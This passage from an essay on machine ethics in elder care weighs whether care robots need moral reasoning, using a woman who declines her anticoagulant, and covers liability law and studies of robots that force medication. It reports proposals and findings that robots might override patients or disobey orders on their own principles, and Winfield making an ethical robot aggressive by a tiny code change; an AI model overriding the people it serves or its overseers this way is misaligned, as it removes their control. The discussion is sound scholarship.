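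A third reason is that robots may be too complex for engineers to foresee everything they will do, so they may need some moral competence of their own. The critics would restrict the setting instead. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but its moves cannot hurt anyone. Erica Neely doubts that restricting the setting will work for machines meant to handle many kinds of situation, and a home is harder to restrict than a Go board. But designers can restrict what the robot is able to do in the home. A robot that can only talk and send messages cannot force anyone to take a tablet, even if it reasons badly.

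Some machine ethicists also hope that moral competence will make people trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the way they developed it, and find it inconsistent to describe a machine as both unpredictable and trustworthy. Winfield also doubts that ethics would increase trust, and thinks explanations are more important. An old person should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and see whether it behaves as she expects.

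A moral robot might also refuse to let people misuse it. The critics ask what it should do if an elderly person wants a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons reply that a doctor can settle this in advance by telling the robot to contact her if the patient drinks more than a certain amount. Neely thinks it depends on what the robot is for. It should bring the wine if it only fetches things its owner cannot reach, but probably not if he has agreed to let it look after his health. Even then, a dying patient might be better off with the wine. Winfield warns that moral machines create a new opportunity for misuse. He and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code.

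Others expect machines to be better at moral reasoning than people, because machines are impartial and never get tired. The critics object that this assumes we know the right answers. They also object that people who leave moral decisions to machines may become worse at making them. The Andersons think machines could do better than people where ethicists agree on what is right, because evolution has biased people towards themselves and their own group. Poulsen compares the worry about lost skills to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful. The worry is more serious in care than this comparison suggests, because carers learn to handle refusals by dealing with them. Formosa and Ryan give care work as an example of where to be cautious.

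The last reason for building moral machines is that we could learn about morality by doing so. The critics doubt this because people's moral judgments depend on emotion and circumstance as well as theory. Winfield says he has learned from his simple robots, among other things, that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve dilemmas better than people. But this is a reason to build such machines in laboratories, and Winfield is sceptical about using them anywhere else.

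He called the proposed moratorium premature because the only explicitly ethical machines at the time were laboratory prototypes. That argument is harder to make in 2026, when ElliQ already has to make some judgments about privacy in people's homes.

### Safety first, with limited moral freedom

Adam Poulsen accepts part of the critics' case. He thinks care robots should be safe by design and make moral decisions only in situations people have chosen beforehand. Within those limits, a robot would adapt its care to each person's values. He would not give a surgical robot this freedom, because changing its behaviour during an operation could injure the patient.

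His example is a self-driving wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect something ahead. It can let an impatient user take the controls, which gives her more independence. If she is about to hit something or someone, it locks her out and drives itself again.

Putting safety first makes sense for a wheelchair, because a collision is immediate and could injure a bystander. It is less clear what putting safety first means when the 82-year-old woman declines her anticoagulant. If safety includes protecting her from a stroke, the robot has to override her every time she declines. If it only means that the robot must not injure her, putting safety first does not settle how the robot should respond. Poulsen would have the robot put wellbeing before pleasure when someone asks for more wine, but a competent refusal of medicine involves more than pleasure. To use his proposal here, designers would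 have to decide where autonomy ranks. They could, for example, forbid the robot to use force or deception, and let the woman's values determine how often it reminds her.

### When should a safe tool call the nurse?

A simpler alternative is a safe tool that leaves all hard decisions to people. Many nurses might prefer this. In interviews for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, critical care nurses said that whoever has the authority to decide must also be accountable, and they rejected robot autonomy in situations involving medication. But an intensive care unit has nurses close by, while a robot at home would have to contact the nurse before acting, which the woman may not want.

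Suppose a nurse has 40 patients, each of whom is prescribed one tablet a day and refuses it one day in ten, independently of the day before. If their robots report every refusal, she will get about four messages a day. If they report only the third refusal in a row, she will get about one a month, but a patient may go without her anticoagulant for two days before anyone knows. Choosing between these settings is a moral decision because it trades the patients' health against their privacy and the nurse's time.

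Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can accept this, because the designer makes that choice in advance. Somebody also has to decide when a heart monitor should sound its alarm, but they point out that nobody expects the monitor to reflect on ethics. The Andersons' reply about the wine supports the critics, because the doctor decides beforehand when the robot should call her. EthEl likewise relies on an overseer's estimates of how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon.

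This answer works well if the robot only has to count refusals, but less well if it has to call the nurse when the woman "seems confused". The designer has chosen that rule, but has not decided whether it applies to her this morning.

Formosa and Ryan think a machine may need to make a moral decision itself when passing it to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. For instance, a self-driving car about to crash has no time to ask anyone. A care robot usually has time to ask the woman it looks after whether it may call a nurse, so there is little reason for it to decide alone. The difficult case is when she seems too confused to give a meaningful answer.

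Whether such a robot counts as a moral agent depends partly on how we define "moral agent". Formosa and Ryan use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine that always pays out the right amount is an implicit ethical agent, because it behaves honestly without representing honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to decide what to do.

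Alejandro Rosas thinks today's care robots can be implicit ethical agents, which follow instructions that link facts to actions while only their programmers think about the moral principles behind those instructions. A robot that looks up its response to a refusal in a table would fit this description. The critics could therefore accept a good deal of top-down design, as long as the robot follows specific rules and does not work them out from a theory.

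### Who is responsible?

If a robot with written rules reports the woman against her wishes, an investigator can find the rule and probably the people who approved it. But those people may not be at fault. A pharmacist might have wrongly marked her statin as dangerous to miss, or the robot might have misheard her.

If the robot learned from examples, the investigator might find thousands of recordings of hundreds of carers. It would be unfair to blame one carer because the robot copied what she did on a busy morning. The company that chose the recordings, tested the robot and sold it is a better candidate for blame. A decision is easier to trace to the person who wrote a rule than to a supplier of training data, but someone can be held responsible in both cases.

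The Andersons want a machine's designers and builders to take the blame for its unethical behaviour. Formosa and Ryan consider the view that this leaves a "responsibility gap", because designers do not fully control a machine that makes some decisions on its own. They compare the machine's owner or developer to a dog owner, who can be partly responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every move. They think regulation can close the gap by making someone legally liable, though this may not satisfy people who want to see an individual punished.

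European Union law already assigns some of this liability. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning, so a manufacturer may still be liable if a robot learned something harmful in a customer's home. People can claim for injuries under the directive, but not for a loss of privacy alone. The General Data Protection Regulation does protect privacy, and it requires whoever is responsible for the robot's data to have a legal basis, such as the woman's explicit consent, for telling the nurse that she refused her tablet.

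The EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee and override high-risk systems. These could include some care robots, such as those that count as medical devices and need outside certification. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. None of these laws requires a robot to reason about ethics.

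### Can either kind of machine act for moral reasons?

Winfield gives the example of someone who stops a child from walking into a hole. He thinks the act is moral, and not just safe, because of the intention behind it. In his view, robots have no intentions, though their designers do. If he is right, neither a top-down nor a bottom-up robot acts for moral reasons the way a good carer does.

A robot may still have functional morality, and here the two strategies differ. If a written rule makes the robot ask for the woman's consent before it calls the nurse, its decision depends on her consent. A trained robot might instead be responding to something that often accompanied consent in its examples, such as a cheerful voice. It could behave well in most cases and still call the nurse when she cheerfully says no.

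Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that a machine that learns its moral principles bottom-up cannot be a moral agent. The argument relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing described in 1936. No program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. Passamonti thinks that a moral agent has to check each new action against its earlier commitments and must always reach a decision, but nobody can guarantee that a machine will finish this check.

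This does not follow, because Turing's result rules out a single test that works for every program, but engineers can prove that many particular programs finish. A designer can also set a time limit, after which the robot asks for help. People sometimes fail to reach a decision too, and we still regard them as moral agents. Passamonti's other objection, that people cannot understand what such a machine has learned, is a better reason to be cautious.

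### How people judge robots that override a refusal

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues tested what people think of a robot that medicates a patient by force. They first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a story in which a robot does this on a doctor's orders. The residents mostly reacted with fear and aversion. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

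When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, they disagreed about whether the human or the robot was worse. Some found a human more disturbing, because she would know what she was doing. But many said they could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons. Two thirds thought the doctor or the robot's programmer was responsible, and many insisted that the robot was not.

The researchers then ran four main experiments. Participants read a story set in 2035, in which a doctor tells a nurse to make sure a patient takes some medicine. The patient refuses, and the nurse has information suggesting the medicine is not absolutely necessary. Each participant read a randomly assigned version in which the nurse was a human or a robot and either forced the patient to take the medicine or respected the refusal. Participants rated the nurse's decision on ten items, each from 1 to 7.

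Three of the experiments gave these results for nurses who used force:

| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower the robot's rating was than the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |

The fourth experiment, with 500 people, found a similar pattern whether the doctor was human or AI. People did not judge a robot nurse more harshly than a human one for respecting the refusal. They generally preferred nurses to respect the refusal, but slightly preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow the doctor's orders.

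These results may not apply to milder ways of overriding a refusal. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier research by Vanderelst and Willems, in which people's judgments of a care robot depended on whether it repeated a request or used force, and on how serious the patient's condition was. People might react very differently to a robot that reminds the woman again or calls the nurse. The medicine in the story was also not strictly necessary, unlike her anticoagulant.

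Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as personal autonomy. But the participants judged what the robot did, and the researchers did not compare ways of designing it. A robot that cannot give medicine by force, no matter who orders it to, would also have respected the patient's refusal without needing to make a moral decision.
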